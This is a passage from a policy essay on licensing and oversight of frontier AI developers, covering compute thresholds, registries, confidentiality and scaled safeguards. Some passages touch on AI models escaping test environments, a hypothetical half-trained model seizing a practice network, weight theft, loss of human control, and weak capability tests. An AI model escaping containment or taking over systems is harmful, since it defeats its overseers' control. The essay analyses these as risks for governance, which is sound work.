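The states haven't filled the gap. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Training without a clear start

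The 1 March example is tidy because the run has a first day and a planned total. Real development is often messier.

A developer might train one model continuously, adding new data every week for years. The Commission treats everything the original developer does after pre-training starts as part of the same model's life, so one notice could cover all of it. Quarterly reports work better here because they are due on fixed dates. A waiting period would need an artificial starting point, such as a new notice whenever the model's total compute had grown by half. The example model would then need new notices at about 4.7 × 10^26 and 7.0 × 10^26 operations. The developer could file each one early and keep training during the waiting period.

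Reinforcement learning on an old model is a more pressing problem. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to favour whatever scored well. Suppose a company trained a model last year with 8 × 10^25 operations and now wants to add 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total, 1.3 × 10^26, is above the American threshold of 10^26, but neither stage is above it alone. The draft in the Federal Register counted reinforcement learning as training, but it applied to a "training run" above the threshold and didn't clearly require companies to add separate stages together.

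The Commission does add them. It also counts computing used to produce data that the developer discards. If a company has a model generate 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the computing for all 100 goes into the total. But last year's model had already passed the EU's lower threshold, so the company would have notified the Commission then, and the new stage doesn't seem to require a second notice. An outside company doing the same work might have to notify. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that an outsider becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original compute, and 5 is well over a third of 8.

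This is a serious gap, given how much developers now rely on later training to improve their models.

Runs can also exceed their plans. Suppose a 90-day run starts on 1 March with a planned total of 8 × 10^25 operations, below the American threshold of 10^26. On 20 May the company decides to extend the run at the same pace, and the run crosses the threshold on 21 June. Under the proposed quarterly rule, the company wouldn't have to report until 15 July. A run a tenth of that size would cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 on the same day, but the company would have to notify the Commission by 3 June, two weeks after deciding to extend the run.

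A waiting period would be awkward here because the company might have to stop in the middle of a training run. One solution is to require notice from any developer whose estimate comes within 30% of the threshold, which is the Commission's margin of error. Some companies would then file notices for runs that never cross the threshold, but that seems a small burden if the notice is short.

### Registering the finished model

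Other proposals would have developers enter their models in an official register instead of announcing training runs. In 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large models. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, worked out a detailed version in *AI Model Registries* (2024), in collaboration with Cuéllar and O'Reilly.

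Developers would register a model before deploying it. The entry would cover the model's size, training compute, data, general design, hardware and security, and the developer's test results. They would check or update their entries twice a year, and could group similar models into families to save work. The threshold would be just above the models of 2024.

McKernon and colleagues deliberately left licensing out of their registry proposal. They argued that licences suit mature industries in which people understand the risks and know which precautions work, and that safety tests and security standards for AI weren't yet developed enough. A registry could gather the information and train the officials that a later licensing system would need. They insisted that the registry wasn't meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, though they listed licensing among the things it could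 make possible.

In the 1 March example, training ends on 29 May. If the company released the model on 1 September, the registry might have no record of it until six months after the run began, and the company's staff could have used the model all summer. But the entry would contain test results, which a notice filed in February could not. The developer could do both, opening the file with a notice before training and completing it before deployment.

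### Secrets and honesty

These notices would be useful to a developer's competitors because they would show how much it was spending on its next model and roughly when the model would be ready. A list of data centres and their defences would also help a thief or a foreign spy.

Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" in the Federal Register and asked for advice on how to store it, though the draft had companies send their first notices by email. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing such information unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence. McKernon and colleagues also wanted a confidential registry, and warned that disclosing details of training methods could help careless developers copy them and intensify the race between companies.

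Merger agencies already face this problem because they hold the private plans of many rival companies. A regulator can also collect less information. The Commerce draft allowed a brief first notice and left the detail for later questions. Inspectors could read the most sensitive material, such as the security plan, at the company's offices and record only whether it met the standard. This would protect the material if the regulator were breached, but leave the regulator with less to consult if something went wrong.

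Confidentiality makes lying easier, because outsiders can't spot a false statement. McKernon and colleagues proposed fines based on a company's turnover, and wanted businesses that use frontier models to check that the models are registered. But customers can't check the registration of a model that the company keeps to itself. A notice before training would need something closer to the US system for dangerous pathogens and toxins, in which officials combine a national database with inspections and background checks.

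Computing leaves evidence that someone other than the developer can report. The Commerce draft would have required separate reports from anyone who acquired a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at 40% of its maximum speed needs about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, so these reports would have shown where a covered run could happen quickly.

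A cloud provider also knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. In the example, 100,000 chips running at full capacity for 90 days could perform 7.7 × 10^26 operations. A notice of 3.1 × 10^26, about 40% of that, is believable. If the company had declared 9 × 10^25, just under the American threshold, it would have been claiming to use only 12% of the chips' capacity, and an official would have good reason to ask how it was using the rest. This check works less well when the developer owns the data centre, because the company then reports on itself.

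A regulator could check a company's claims against its electricity records, which come from the utility. If each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw about 1.4 kilowatts, the example run needs 140 megawatts, or roughly 300 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days. The records would reveal a false claim that the site was nearly idle, but not that a company was training a new model while claiming to serve customers with an old one, since both keep the chips busy. To tell training from serving customers, the regulator would need the data centre's own records of what it ran, and someone able to interpret them.

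## Using model size to decide who is covered

A rule about "large" training runs has to define "large". Most laws and bills use training compute, and the threshold they choose greatly affects how many models are covered. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) quotes estimates that, by April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only two with more than 10^26.

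### Why lawmakers count operations

Pistillo and colleagues, in the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, give several reasons for using training compute to decide who is covered. Every developer needs compute to train a model. The amount can be measured objectively, and the developer can estimate it before training and an outsider can verify it afterwards. The largest training runs cost many millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies.

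Compute is also a rough guide to ability. As developers add compute, parameters and data, a model's errors in predicting new text fall fairly smoothly, but its practical abilities improve less evenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 were close to useless at arithmetic, and then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for nearly right answers. But nearly right answers are often useless, so the jumps still matter in practice. Officials can therefore use a compute figure to judge that a model is probably stronger than its smaller contemporaries, but not to determine whether it would help someone make a virus.

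Developers can estimate the figure from the design of the model, using a common rule of thumb:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters (not the number of chips, as in the Commission's formula) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

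Training a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. This is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a third of the 10^26 threshold in American state laws. To reach the American threshold with the same number of parameters, the company would need nearly three times as much data.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models *N* is the number in use. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds. A model's advertised size can therefore be a poor guide to whether the law covers it.

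The formula also gives a regulator a second way to check a company's figure, using the model's size and the amount of training data instead of the chips and how long they ran. If the two results differ by a factor of five, the regulator has reason to ask the company why.

### Where the lines are now

The American figures are mostly the same for compute but differ on which companies count as large. Larger developers generally have heavier duties. The table uses the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

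| Law or bill | Compute line | Additional company test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | None |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26, including later training | "Large" developers: more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | "Large" developers: more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, set by decree | None for its safety duties |
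| FRONTIER Act, basic tier | 10^26, including later training | None |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | Same | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | Same | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months |

A model above the EU's threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The American thresholds are simpler, though the July bill's is misprinted as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives the intended figure, 10^26.

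Trahan has since revised the bill, so the July figures may be out of date. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July text, has not formally signed on to the new version. Hashim and colleagues compare the new version with the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts but don't give thresholds for any of the three.

The company tests can produce odd results. A laboratory that earns $30 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI in three years would be "large" under the July bill but not in California. A software company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $300 million on AI, including one run above 10^26, would be large in California but not under the bill. A laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier under both, however much it spent.

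An earlier federal draft would not have covered such a laboratory at all. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June 2026 draft behind the FRONTIER Act, unlike the state laws, set a minimum revenue even for an ordinary "frontier developer". The July bill dropped that test for the basic tier. It also defines spending broadly, so a company can't lower its total by recording research as a long-term investment, and it counts affiliates.

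California's revenue threshold is partly the result of bargaining. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. They also removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

### How a fixed line ages

Suppose a legislature chooses the right number today. Within a few years it will probably be wrong, for two opposite reasons.

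The first is that developers keep using more compute. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that the amount used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), put frontier models at 10^25 to 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^26 was therefore above every existing model, but two models had crossed it less than a year later.

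*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts what will happen to both lines by the end of 2028:

| Line | Public models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

If the median estimates are right, the American threshold will cover nearly three times as many models in 2028 as the European threshold did in 2025. Most of these models will no longer be at the frontier by then. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, worry that this would give a small regulator too much to oversee and burden companies that pose little risk.

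The second problem is that developers find better ways to train models. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. Those estimates predate the recent use of AI to do much of the research, which could speed up the gains.

If efficiency triples each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations would take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and about 1.1 × 10^25 after two. At the slower rate of 2.5 times a year, the two-year figure would be 1.6 × 10^25. Both two-year figures are far below the American line and only just above the European one. After a third year, the computation needed would be below both lines.

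A single threshold cannot track both the frontier and a particular dangerous ability, because these trends require moving it in opposite directions. To keep covering only the frontier, the regulator must raise the threshold about as fast as the largest training runs grow. But it must lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient if it wants to keep covering models with that ability.

The right correction depends on what society does with the time before an ability spreads. Pistillo and colleagues hope that people will use it to develop defences. That hope is reasonable for software flaws but weaker for biological weapons, since good instructions for making one may be about as dangerous in three years as they are today. A legislature worried mainly about hacking could raise the size threshold as frontier models grow, but one worried about pandemics probably couldn't.

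Models below the threshold can already cause concern. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that SB 53's threshold would not cover the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. US government tests indicated that those models were far easier to hijack, or to prompt into bypassing their safeguards, than similar American ones. Weak safeguards matter more as a model's abilities improve, though they don't by themselves make it dangerous.

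### What training compute leaves out

Until about 2024, most of the effort went into the first long stage of training, and a count of the operations in that stage captured most of what made a model capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that this stage traditionally used roughly 99% of training compute. By mid-2025, observers in the industry estimated that later stages used 10–20% of the total, and many expected that share to grow.

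This makes the definition of training compute more important, because a model's total can cross the threshold even when no single stage does, as with the company that added reinforcement learning to last year's model. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the later stages too. But Pistillo and colleagues note that published estimates usually include only the final run of the first stage, so outsiders who compare them with the legal threshold may wrongly conclude that a model is exempt.

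Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases. If a run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, should the repeated work count twice? Should the law count an experimental technique that used a lot of compute and achieved nothing? What if a covered model produces a more efficient design, and the company uses it to train a new model below the size threshold? A regulator could answer each question, but states might answer differently, so a developer could legally train the same model without notice in one state but not in another.

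**Compute at the time of use.** In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Such models do better on many tasks when they reason for longer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10^11 for the example model with 4 × 10^11 parameters. A 1,000-token answer takes 8 × 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 99,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is a hundred times larger and the answer may be much better, but the training compute is still 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The attack on HAWK came from 60 hours of this sort of computation, none of which would count toward a training threshold.

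Adding all use to the total wouldn't solve the problem. If customers generated a trillion tokens a day with the example model, that use alone would exceed 10^26 operations after about four months. The threshold would then cover a popular but harmless model and might miss a dangerous one that a few people used in secret. It makes more sense to leave use out of the threshold and test covered models with plenty of thinking time.

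A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, a method called distillation, as Stanford did with Alpaca. If the example model generates 2 × 10^12 tokens of training material for a model with 2 × 10^10 parameters, training the small model takes 2.4 × 10^23 operations and generating the material takes another 1.6 × 10^24. Even if the law counts both, as the Commission's guidelines do for synthetic data, the total is less than a fifth of the EU's threshold.

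The small model would normally be weaker than its teacher, so exempting it may be acceptable. If the teacher were dangerous enough, a weaker copy could still be a problem. A law could cover any model distilled from a covered one, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. That rule would be difficult to enforce because the small model's developer may have bought the teacher's answers through an ordinary customer account.

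A biological model trained on DNA or protein sequences might help someone design a pathogen even though it cannot write ordinary text. Such models tend to be much smaller than general ones. Training one with 10^10 parameters on 2 × 10^12 tokens of sequence data would take 1.2 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the example model's total.

Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for this reason, a thousand times lower than its general one. The July FRONTIER Act has no such threshold, and it defines a frontier model as one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses, so it would exclude a purely biological model of any size. That is a large gap for a licensing law concerned with biological weapons. Compute alone would be an awkward way to fill it, because a threshold of 10^23 would also cover many harmless models for drug research. The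 test would probably also have to consider the type of data and whether it includes data on dangerous pathogens.

### The argument over compute

Supporters of compute thresholds accept most of these limits. Pistillo and colleagues want regulators to use the threshold as a filter for deciding where to look more closely, and want the law to include a way of updating it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also treats compute as an initial measure, and describes the trade-off in setting the threshold. A threshold above the frontier leaves existing models alone and applies to new ones whose abilities are hard to predict. One at the frontier covers models that may already be dangerous. Setting it below the frontier is the most cautious option but may create needless work.

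In 2024, Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against the approach. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, so compute thresholds are likely to fail to reduce risk. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the choice of 10^26 arbitrary and draws attention to the role of data. It also notes that most developers of well-known commercial models don't disclose their compute, so the figures for GPT-4 (2.2 × 10^25 operations) and Google's Gemini 1.5 (5.0 × 10^25) are outside estimates.

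Secrecy is the easiest of these objections to answer, because a law can require disclosure. Arbitrariness doesn't rule out a size threshold either. A speed limit of 70 is also arbitrary, since drivers at 71 are not much more dangerous than drivers at 69.

Using compute only as an initial filter partly resolves the more serious question of whether it tracks risk well enough. The regulator can review a harmless model above the threshold and exempt it, but nobody reviews a dangerous model that falls below. The threshold therefore needs to be set low, and the harmless models it covers need to be exempted quickly.

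A size threshold is easier to justify for notification than for licensing, because wrongly requiring a notice only creates some paperwork for a company, while wrongly requiring a licence could delay its product for months. Congress could reasonably require notices for models trained with more than 10^25 operations and still want much better evidence before making a developer wait for permission.

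### Regulating companies instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan, a policy analyst and a legal scholar, think the law should target companies, applying frontier rules to developers that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or on compute. In July 2025 they expected this to cover five to ten American firms. Financial regulators already focus on companies, because banks and insurers change their products faster than a legislature can define them.

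Their proposal deals with several of the problems above. It covers a company that spends billions on AI whether its progress comes from larger training runs, better algorithms or longer reasoning, and it includes work the company never releases. The rules would have covered OpenAI's research model in July 2026 without anyone having to decide whether the company had trained it for sale. Some dangers also concern the company rather than any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or a thief stealing a secret training method.

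Spending thresholds can miss newcomers. A small company could download an open-weight model for free, modify it cheaply and stay far below any spending threshold. The thresholds also become outdated, because better algorithms reduce the money as well as the compute needed for a given ability. The approach also depends on the largest spenders having the most dangerous models. That has mostly been true of general-purpose models so far, but it is less likely to hold for biological ones.

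Ball and Ramakrishnan want to give rules for models less emphasis rather than abolish them. They leave open how strict the duties on companies should be, so their idea is compatible with either licensing companies or requiring only disclosure.

A legislature could also base coverage directly on what a model can do. Someone would have to test the model first, however, and Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. The four options compare roughly as follows.

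| Basis for coverage | Cost of applying it | Predictability | Ease of gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Low, since developers plan it anyway | High before a run, lower if the developer keeps extending it | Easy just above the line, hard far above it |
| Measured capability | High, because it needs skilled testers and repeated tests | Low, because the result comes after training | Fairly easy if the developer runs its own tests and doesn't try hard |
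| AI spending | Moderate, because accountants must decide what counts as AI | High, since companies set budgets ahead | Moderate, through partners or creative accounting |
| Company revenue | Very low, since companies already report it | High | Hard for an established firm, but a rich laboratory with no product is exempt without trying |

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will stop training runs just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to keep revenue below $500 million. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25. It would give up 6% of its compute but hardly any ability, because a model's errors fall slowly as compute increases. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^26 would have to give up 80% of its compute, which is too much if it wants to compete at the frontier.

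Combining tests can help, depending on whether a company must meet all of them or only one. The July bill's upper tiers require high revenue *and* high spending, so a company can avoid them by staying below either figure. If the bill said "or", the company would have to stay below both. The laboratory with no revenue and $2 billion of spending would then be in the "large" tier, where it seems to belong. But so would some ordinary businesses with $50 million in revenue if they trained a single model above 10^26, so the revenue figure would need to be higher.

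The best starting point for a licensing regime is probably to cover companies above a spending threshold and, separately, any model above a compute threshold. The spending threshold would cover the leading developers' entire operations, and the compute threshold would cover a newcomer's large training run. Capability tests could then determine which of the covered models need permission for release. This approach would still miss a cheap but dangerous model from an unknown developer. Of the bases in the table, only capability could cover such a model, and only if someone knew the model existed.

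### Who should update the line

Any size threshold goes out of date, so someone needs the power to change it. Legislatures are reluctant to delegate this power because whoever holds it decides which companies the law covers.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. According to the California Assembly analysis, legislators removed this power before the bill passed and instead required yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology, starting in 2027. Any change would then require a new law. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists what the department must consider, including thresholds in federal law and international standards, how easily a developer can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify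 the answer. These criteria favour compute and revenue over capability, because a company can look up its own revenue but may dispute the result of a capability test for months.

A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) listed which companies to cover among the design decisions California had yet to settle.

According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a 2025 federal bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition to replace the bill's 10^26 threshold, but the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. In Europe, by contrast, the Commission can change the threshold itself, though the Parliament or the member states can block the change.

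The July FRONTIER Act would let an under secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. The under secretary would have to consider advances in algorithms, even though these are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. Reviews would take place at least every two years, and a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If efficiency tripled each year, a developer could match the original ability with about a sixteenth of the compute after two and a half years, which is roughly the two years between reviews plus the 180-day delay.

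A threshold that can be raised but not lowered reassures small companies that an official won't suddenly extend the law to them, and it prevents the number of covered models from growing without limit. But this rule makes sense only if the law is meant to cover just the most advanced models. If Congress wants to control particular abilities, it needs to let someone lower the threshold.

An automatic rule would avoid some of the delay. SB 1047, a California bill that the Governor vetoed in 2024, came close to having one. The bill first set its threshold at 10^26 operations alone, and a later version added a requirement that the compute cost at least $100 million. At $2 per hour for each of the chips in the 1 March example, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. If the price of compute halved, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold would in effect rise to that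 level without a new vote. Like the FRONTIER Act's threshold, though, this one would only rise as computing got cheaper.

Another option is to set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. The regulator would have to publish the figure in advance, say once a year, because companies don't know the size of their rivals' runs. Even then, a competitor's much larger training run could exempt a developer whose own model was no safer than before.

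It might be more workable to let the regulator propose raising or lowering the threshold every year, with the legislature able to block a change within a few months. An increase could take effect quickly, since it only removes duties. A decrease would need a longer delay, so that companies that had already booked chips could finish the training run or apply for a license. The regulator would also need the power to add a single model below the threshold, as the Commission can, in case a small developer finds a much cheaper way to train before the next review.

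## Risk management duties and safeguards that rise with scale

A law that covers a developer must also specify the developer's duties. Most proposals borrow the risk management cycle used in nuclear power and aviation. The developer works out what could go wrong, decides how much risk to accept, and adds safeguards until the risk falls below that level. A licensing regime can make permission depend on any of these steps.

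### The cycle, step by step

A company planning a model that may turn out to be good at hacking starts by listing who could do harm with the model, and how. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the European Union's AI Act, tells developers to consider at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

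The company then estimates each risk. Suppose 200 criminal groups a year try to break into hospital computers, and 1% of them would succeed without the model. If tests suggest the model would raise the success rate to 3%, releasing it adds four successful break-ins a year. Real estimates are much rougher. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out in June 2026 that experts have no agreed methods for evaluating hacking ability, weapons-related ability or loss of control.

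Next, the company compares the estimate with the risk it has decided to accept, say one extra break-in a year. It should set this level before training, because by the end of the 90-day run in the 1 March example it would have spent more than $400 million on chips and would be tempted to find whatever it had built acceptable. The Code therefore asks for measurable levels, set in advance and based on what the model can do. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that each developer chooses its own level.

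Four break-ins is over the limit of one, so the company needs safeguards that prevent at least three of them. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, changing the model's behaviour and giving users access in stages, according to the law firm BCLP.

The company then writes a safety case. For this model, the company might argue that the model can carry out the attacks, but that filters stop customers from using it that way, that skilled testers spent 500 hours trying to get past the filters and failed, and that the extra risk is therefore below one break-in a year. This structure lets a regulator challenge each step of the argument. If a tester later gets past the filters, it will be clear which step has failed.

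After deployment, the company watches how people use the model and reports serious incidents. What it learns may change the first estimate of risk, and the company then repeats the process.

Somebody inside the company has to be responsible for managing risk. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission publication, covers the Code's four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance that the risk management system works. This division makes it harder for a manager who wants to launch a product to be the only person who declares it safe.

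A regulator can't demand every step at once, because some of the evidence doesn't exist until later.

| Stage | What a licence could require | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | A list of risks, the accepted level of each, a test schedule, secure computers and a rule for stopping the run | What the model will be able to do |
| Before internal deployment | Test results, protection of the weights, limits on what the model's agents can reach, and monitoring of staff use | How outsiders will use the model or try to misuse it |
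| Before release | A full safety case, attempts to break the safeguards, and a plan for handling incidents | Abilities that users will discover later |

A safety case written before training could argue only that the run is safe to conduct.

### Lessons from biological laboratories

Safeguards that rise with the danger have a precedent in biology. US government guidelines sort laboratory work into four biosafety levels, each adding safeguards to those of the level below.

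| Level | Typical microbe | Typical precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Ordinary good practice, such as washing hands |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and enclosed cabinets for work that could create a spray |
| 3 | The bacterium that causes tuberculosis | Two sets of self-closing doors, inward airflow, and cabinets for all open work with the microbe |
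| 4 | Ebola virus | Suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets, in an isolated zone |

These levels are mainly meant to prevent accidents. A separate set of US rules, for "select agents", also guards against theft and misuse. A laboratory can't legally hold a listed microbe or toxin, such as the anthrax bacterium, until it has registered with the federal government. This registration works as a licence, because officials inspect the laboratory and can refuse or revoke registration, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. For the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, the laboratory must also keep assessing whether its staff are trustworthy and put more physical barriers around the material.

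An AI developer has to both keep its agents from escaping a test environment and keep thieves from copying its models' weights.

A laboratory usually knows which microbe it has ordered and can prepare the right room in advance, whereas a developer finds out what it has made only by testing it. Laboratories sometimes receive unidentified samples, which they handle cautiously until they know more, and developers can do the same with a new model. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third of its own safety levels because it couldn't rule out that the model needed those safeguards, although tests hadn't shown that it did.

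### The companies' own levels

Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels loosely on biosafety levels. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies with different names. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Safety framework | How it sets the levels | What changes at a higher level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | AI Safety Levels, based mainly on help with weapons and on AI research ability | Stronger protection of weights and stronger limits on misuse |
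| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "High" if a model could make existing routes to severe harm worse, "Critical" if it could open new ones | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Separate "critical capability levels" for each type of risk | More security against theft, and a review of the safety case before release |

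All three policies set their levels by ability, not by training compute, but they differ in when the safeguards start. Under OpenAI's policy, the company could use a model rated High internally before the safeguards for release were ready. Google DeepMind's policy extends its safety case reviews to large internal deployments for some levels of AI research ability. A regulator could set this timing for all developers, which might matter more than agreeing on names for the levels.

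The levels also aren't fixed. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version, which separates the safeguards it will put in place on its own from stronger ones that it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. OpenAI's 2025 policy lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Both changes are understandable for a company that fears losing ground to less careful competitors, but a developer couldn't make them if its licence contained the original promise.

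### One model crosses a danger level

The company in the earlier example, whose 90-day run starts on 1 March, is legally required to test its model during training because the run is so large. The first tests find nothing alarming. In a test on 20 April, the half-trained model takes over every machine on a practice network without help, which puts it above the danger level for hacking.

The company has to change its security that day, because the weights are already worth stealing. If the model has a trillion parameters at one byte each, the weights fill one terabyte. A thief could copy them in about 13 minutes over an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the servers holding the weights to one megabyte per second, the theft takes more than 11 days, and the security team has a decent chance of noticing. The company also requires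 two people to approve any access to the weights. Before the next test, it checks that the practice network has no route to the internet, because the network in Anthropic's tests earlier in 2026 had one by mistake.

Access changes when training ends on 29 May. Staff may use the model only for approved projects, and the company monitors the model's agents and can cut them off. The first outside users are organisations that maintain important software, as with the restricted programme for Claude Mythos Preview. They get a few months to find and repair flaws in that software. The public gets access only after testers have tried hard to defeat the filters.

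Monitoring is difficult at large scale. Suppose a company's customers send 100 million requests a day and one in a million is a serious attempt to attack someone. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would catch 95 attacks and miss five. It would also flag about 100,000 innocent requests, far too many for people to read. The company could have a second, slower model sort the flagged requests and pass a few hundred to its staff. Even then, a request to find flaws in software looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an attacker, so the company may need to verify who its customers are.

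If the model had crossed a biological danger level instead, the company would tighten security in much the same way but restrict access differently. Few customers have a legitimate need for instructions on making a virus spread more easily, so the company could block that whole subject and make exceptions for laboratories it has checked.

### Size for tests, ability for safeguards

The company in this example had to run tests because its training run was large, and it then had to add safeguards because of what the tests found. Many proposals set duties this way, mostly because of cost.

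Suppose 100 models exceed a compute threshold and five are dangerous. Testing costs $2 million per model, and full safeguards cost $50 million per model. Requiring safeguards for all 100 would cost $5 billion, nearly all of it spent on harmless models. Testing all 100 and requiring safeguards only for the dangerous ones would cost $450 million ($200 million for tests and $250 million for safeguards). If the tests identified only four of the five, the total would fall to $400 million, but one dangerous model would go without safeguards.

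So the cheaper approach depends on good tests, which the field doesn't yet have for several of the most serious risks. One answer is to treat size as a warning sign where tests are weak. An early draft bill from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, did roughly this. According to Zvi's *RTFB*, the draft initially placed a model in the "medium-concern" tier if its final training run used at least 10^24 operations. A model reached the "high-concern" tier if it had a capability that could pose major security risks, or if it was at or very near the frontier. The newest models would therefore have faced the stricter duties even if nobody had found a dangerous ability in them.

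Some safeguards must be in place before test results are available, because a thief who steals the weights before testing still gets any capabilities the tests would have found. Basic security and containment should therefore depend on the planned size of the training run, and the most expensive protections on measured ability. The Code similarly calls for lighter evaluations at trigger points during development, which developers may define by compute, time or the number of users.

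### What Europe and California already require

A developer that signs the European Code commits to setting the levels of risk it will accept and then deciding whether to proceed. According to *AI Act Documents*, a website that reproduces the text, the decision covers development, sale and use, so the commitment can apply well before release. The developer must also give the EU's AI Office a report on the model before placing it on the market, and review its framework at least every 12 months.

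The Code's deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm. A developer has 2 days if its model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

Signing the Code is optional, but the duties in the AI Act are binding, so Meta, which refused to sign in 2025, has to show in some other way that it manages the risks. The Code comes close to licensing in that the regulator receives the safety evidence before the product reaches customers. But the developer decides whether its evidence is good enough, and can release the product without waiting for a reply.

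California's SB 53 requires less and leaves more to the company. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, their governance and their procedures for identifying, assessing and reducing major risks, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the state's lawmakers. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This provision is unusual and valuable because most disclosure laws apply only once a model is released.

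The law's weakness is that it mainly holds each company to its own promises. One developer might promise to stop training if its model can take over a practice network, while another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". If both models take over the network and both companies continue training, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. This gives companies a reason to promise less.

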